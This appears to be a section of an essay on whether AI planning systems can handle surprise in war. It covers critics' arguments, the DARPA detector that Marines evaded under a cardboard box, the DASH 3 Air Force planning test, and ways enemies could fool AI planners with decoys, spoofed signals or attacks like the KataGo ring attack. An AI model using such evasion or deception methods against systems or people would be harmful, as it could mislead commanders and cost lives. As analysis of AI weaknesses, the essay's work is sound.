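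Evidence is scarcest for the longest horizons, where Barak and Edelman expect intelligence to matter least. The Metaculus Cup looks only about four months ahead. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that a proper test of ten-year forecasts takes ten years, and competent AI forecasters haven't existed for nearly that long. One unusually long record of human forecasts comes from *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which examined predictions for up to 25 years ahead that experts had made in 1988 and 1997. Over the same decades, specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders, so the length of the horizon alone doesn't determine how much knowledge helps.

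## Do these results carry over to war?

Military writers are among the firmest critics of trained planners. They know that machines win at chess, Go and simulated dogfights, but they argue that war is different because an enemy can do things that appear in no training data. If they are right, we can learn little from games about how trained planners would perform in war, where surprise matters most.

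### Why command might be beyond a trained system

Suppose an enemy's guns fall silent along one stretch of the front. A system trained on past battles might report that silence usually comes before a withdrawal. This relies on induction, which is reasoning from many cases to a general pattern. A commander might instead ask why these guns went silent. The enemy may have run out of shells, moved the guns, or decided to invite an attack there. Looking for the explanation that best fits puzzling facts is called abduction.

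In *We’ll never have a model of an AI major-general*, Hunter and Bowen argue that war demands abduction, that machine learning relies on induction, and that induction cannot replace abduction. They conclude that more data or computing power would not help with decisions about either a single skirmish or a whole campaign.

The biggest hurdle Hunter and Bowen identify is undecidability, a result from mathematical logic. For some kinds of question, no program can give the right answer in every case. They cite a 2019 proof that no program can work out who wins from every position in the card game Magic: The Gathering. But this result only rules out a program that is always right. A planner in a war has to do better than its enemy in the cases that come up, and nobody has shown that people can answer undecidable questions in every case either.

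*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) starts from the work of John Boyd, an American military theorist who described combat decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Johnson thinks the many readers who took Boyd's lesson to be that the faster side wins neglected orientation, the step in which people make sense of what they see by drawing on experience, culture and new information. Speeding up the rest of the loop helps little if the machine has misunderstood the situation.

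Johnson also claims, almost without qualification, that an enemy can exploit a system's blind spots by inventing tactics that go "beyond the training set", which the system can neither predict nor counter effectively. He considers such weaknesses structural, so developers cannot simply patch them. His clearest example is a crisis between nuclear powers. There are so few real cases that a system would have to train on simulations, which may be wrong about how the other side would react.

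A third version of the argument comes from economics. When a good becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheap bread increases the demand for butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, apply this to machine learning, which they say makes prediction cheap. By prediction they mean filling in missing information from the data at hand. What becomes more valuable is good data and judgment, which is their word for deciding what is worth having and at what cost. They sort military tasks accordingly:

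| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear aims | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (strikes on the wrong target) |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

They expect the conditions that suit machines to be common in a supply office and rare in battle. If AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever enemy will try to change the problem, for instance by corrupting the data, spreading disinformation or trying to split an alliance instead of fighting its army. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) adds that the liberal order that encourages AI innovation also makes subversive conflict easier.

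In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the journal article that grew out of their essay, Goldfarb and Lindsay predict that armies with AI will depend on people more than before, and that their wars will involve much uncertainty and controversy. They don't conclude that people can always outwit a machine, or predict that the side without AI will win.

### Which premises were about the technology of the time?

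Several of these premises describe machine learning as it was around 2022. Johnson writes of static algorithms trained on fixed datasets. Hunter and Bowen treat general AI as science fiction and cite the view that no known research programme could lead to it. Goldfarb and Lindsay classify nearly all of AI's impressive successes, including Go, as successes of prediction. That last claim was doubtful even then, because Go programs also search ahead, and KataGo learned without any human games.

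The premise about abduction has held up worst. Agents playing ARC-AGI-3 have to guess the hidden rules, test the guess and revise it. When Singh and colleagues secretly altered GPT-5.5's computer tasks, it usually worked out the cause. Both look like abduction, which is reasoning from puzzling facts to an explanation. A system that learned from data can evidently still reason this way.

Hunter and Bowen could reply that a small game with fixed rules allows few explanations, while a general has to consider countless ones and faces an enemy who plants false clues. That is a fair point, but it makes command a harder version of something machines can already do, whereas they originally argued that the two kinds of logic are not interchangeable and that no amount of data or computing power would let one replace the other.

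Other premises are about war itself, and better AI does not remove them. Reliable information is scarce, enemies lie, plans go wrong by accident, and a machine cannot settle how many lives an objective is worth. But most of these problems also affect people. CEPA, a think tank, cites the fall of the Iraqi city of Mosul to Islamic State as something AI could not have prevented. US Central Command believed that the Iraqi army would repel an attack by a few thousand fighters. Its figures included "ghost soldiers", who received half their pay in return for not turning up. An algorithm given those figures would presumably have made the same mistake as the people who relied on them.

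Johnson concedes that human decisions in such conditions are far from perfect and claims only that experience, emotion, culture and luck give people "a sporting chance". The strongest lasting premise is the one about values, because a planner has to get its aims from somewhere. But this doesn't protect the planner's enemy, because once a commander decides that the hill is worth taking, the defenders face whatever plan the machine produces.

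### The Marines and the cardboard box

The best-known military story about surprising an AI system comes from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA was developing a system to detect approaching people. Its engineers trained the system for six days while Marines walked around in front of it. Then they put it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to approach and touch it undetected.

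All eight people evaded the system. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two moved while hidden under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The system had learned to recognise people who were walking, and none of these five looked like someone walking.

The system in this story was a detector, not a planner, though people often cite the story as proof that human creativity defeats military AI. It judged whether the sensor data showed a person, without considering what the Marines might do next or choosing a response. Its training also covered only six days with one small group. The test therefore shows how badly a recogniser can fail in a new situation when its training data is narrow, and is much weaker evidence about systems trained on millions of varied cases.

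It still matters for planners, because a planner acts on the data from its sensors. Even a planner that reasoned well would have planned as if the traffic circle were empty if it had relied on this detector. The Marines could have defeated it without knowing how it reasoned.

The story is also thinly documented. Scharre's account is an anecdote based on the recollections of Phil Root, a DARPA official, and doesn't include the detector's error rates or design. There is no particular reason to doubt that it happened, but the most useful missing fact is whether a box would still have fooled the detector after retraining.

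Simple approaches may fool more sophisticated systems too. Hunter and Bowen write in a note that Goldfarb and Lindsay doubted the AlphaDogfight's value as evidence because the program was so adapted to complex threats that a simpler one fooled it.

### Planning against the clock in Las Vegas

In September 2025, the US Air Force compared AI tools with military staff in a test of actual planning. A unit from Nellis Air Force Base ran the experiment, known as DASH 3, at an unclassified site in downtown Las Vegas. It focused on the *course of action*, a proposed sequence of steps for carrying out what a commander wants. For a bombing raid, this might include the route, the refuelling, the jamming of enemy radar and the timing of each.

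Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives the Air Force's own account. Six companies and one in-house team brought tools, and operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain. The tools produced courses of action in under a minute, and the best of them reached 97 percent "viability and tactical validity". People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their options qualified. (Henley also quotes a saving of up to 90 percent, which would mean nearly two minutes.)

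The comparison favors the machines because it sets the best of several tools against the typical human result. Henley gives no score for the other tools or for the best human team.

Preparation also explains part of the gap. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that everyone received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. The company behind the winning tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The human planners had to absorb the material themselves, and often forgot or misremembered it under pressure.

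The organisers had also chosen problems outside the operators' normal training. Some were standard Air Force tasks, such as planning an airstrike, but others were as unusual as protecting a Navy ship drifting without power. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers deliberately put stress on the staff, who used unclassified stand-ins for the systems they knew.

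These conditions make the result a poor estimate of how good military planners are at their jobs, but a more interesting test of novelty. The unfamiliarity seems to have hurt the people more than the tools, whereas the usual argument depends on people coping better with unfamiliar problems. The tools had no experience of joint operations either, but they could use the whole briefing at once. When everything relevant about a new situation is written down, a machine may handle it better than a person who has to learn it in an hour.

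A high viability score did not mean that a plan would defeat an enemy. War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, explains viability as whether a plan could work within constraints such as fuel and the make-up of the force. A raid is viable in this sense if the aircraft can reach the target with the right weapons and return. It may still fail if the enemy has moved the target, placed a decoy there or guessed the route.

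Other parts of real operations were missing or simplified. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so people added events such as closed airfields by hand. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use. He also said that drawing up courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions", good enough to start from but needing more work.

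An earlier round in the summer of 2025 shows why speed alone is a poor measure. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. That is 400 times as many plans per minute, the figure Breaking Defense (2025) gives. But some of the plans would not have worked, and Major General Robert Claude said that people would have to check the software's plans for the foreseeable future. The Air Force was more positive in Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, which reports that the software was as accurate as people.

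Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, suggests assessing such systems more broadly, by whether they make the battlefield easier to understand, support sound reasoning under uncertainty, and improve decisions through feedback and learning. An experiment that marks plans against known constraints partly tests reasoning, but it hardly tests learning from an enemy's response.

The Pentagon has started using AI in headquarters without waiting for such a test. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, which continuously scans intelligence and operational systems. The system turns what it finds into options for commanders within seconds, but people still select the targets.

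### What an enemy changes

Four differences separate war from the games in which planners have excelled, and they don't all favour the same side.

#### Nobody has the full rules

The rules of Go and poker fix what every move does. Johnson notes that an adversary in war rarely plays by the same rules and often tries to change them or invent new ones. No general has a complete list of what the enemy can do, so no strategy in war has the guarantee that game theory provides in poker.

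This favours people over a planner that can search only within a fixed simulation, but less so over a language-model agent, which can read a report about a new weapon and include the weapon in its next plan. People also make unstated assumptions, and an enemy who relies on ordinary military habits can be as easy to surprise as a machine.

#### There are few repetitions

KataGo could learn from millions of games, while a country may fight one major war in a generation. People can learn something useful from a handful of examples, so the shortage of real cases hurts a trained system more than it hurts them, especially in strategy. Small engagements happen far more often, and a system can learn from them much as it would from games.

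The rarity of war also limits the human side, because someone looking for a weakness in the machine needs repeated attempts to find out what works. But rarity does favour the weaker side, human or machine, because luck has less chance to even out.

#### The board can lie

An army can give an AI planner false information about which forces are on the battlefield. Chess and poker programs don't face this problem, because a chess position contains no false pieces, and a poker player can hide a card but can't make it appear to the program as a different one. War on the Rocks describes how decoy formations and spoofed signals could mislead a headquarters without anyone touching its software. The system would then produce a plan that made sense given the false information but didn't fit the real battlefield.

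Experienced officers might notice that something is wrong, but only if they look. Johnson cites research in which people deferred more to machines as situations became more demanding and stressful. A well-written recommendation can also hide a weak assumption. A headquarters that has cut most of its analysts would be particularly vulnerable. War on the Rocks suggests that China's army may be especially vulnerable too, because its procurement documents present AI partly as a remedy for weaknesses among its officers.

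For now, deception therefore gives people an advantage over planners that take their data as given. This is the best-supported military reason to expect surprise to work. But a machine could gain the same advantage by planning deceptions itself. The poker program Libratus bluffed, and a system that can model what the enemy's sensors will report could choose where to place decoys.

#### The enemy's system is not available for practice

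An army would keep its planner secret and update it without notice, and an enemy's failed experiments would lead to casualties. This strongly favours the planner, because the enemy couldn't get the unlimited practice that exposed KataGo's weakness. The Marines at the traffic circle weren't under fire, so they could try whatever they liked.

Secrecy is incomplete, though, because armies capture enemy equipment and increasingly use versions of commercial models. In August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil to its workforce's AI platform, according to War on the Rocks. An enemy could practise on the closest public model and hope that its weaknesses carry over, as they sometimes did in Go with attacks such as the ring attack. It is unknown whether this would work against a planning system with different data, tools and human reviewers.

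The time it takes to fix a weakness matters more in war than in games. KataGo needed up to five months of training on ring positions before it reliably beat the original attack. That delay mattered little to Go players, but an army that found a comparable weakness in an enemy's AI planner could plan its main offensive around it and would need it to work only once.
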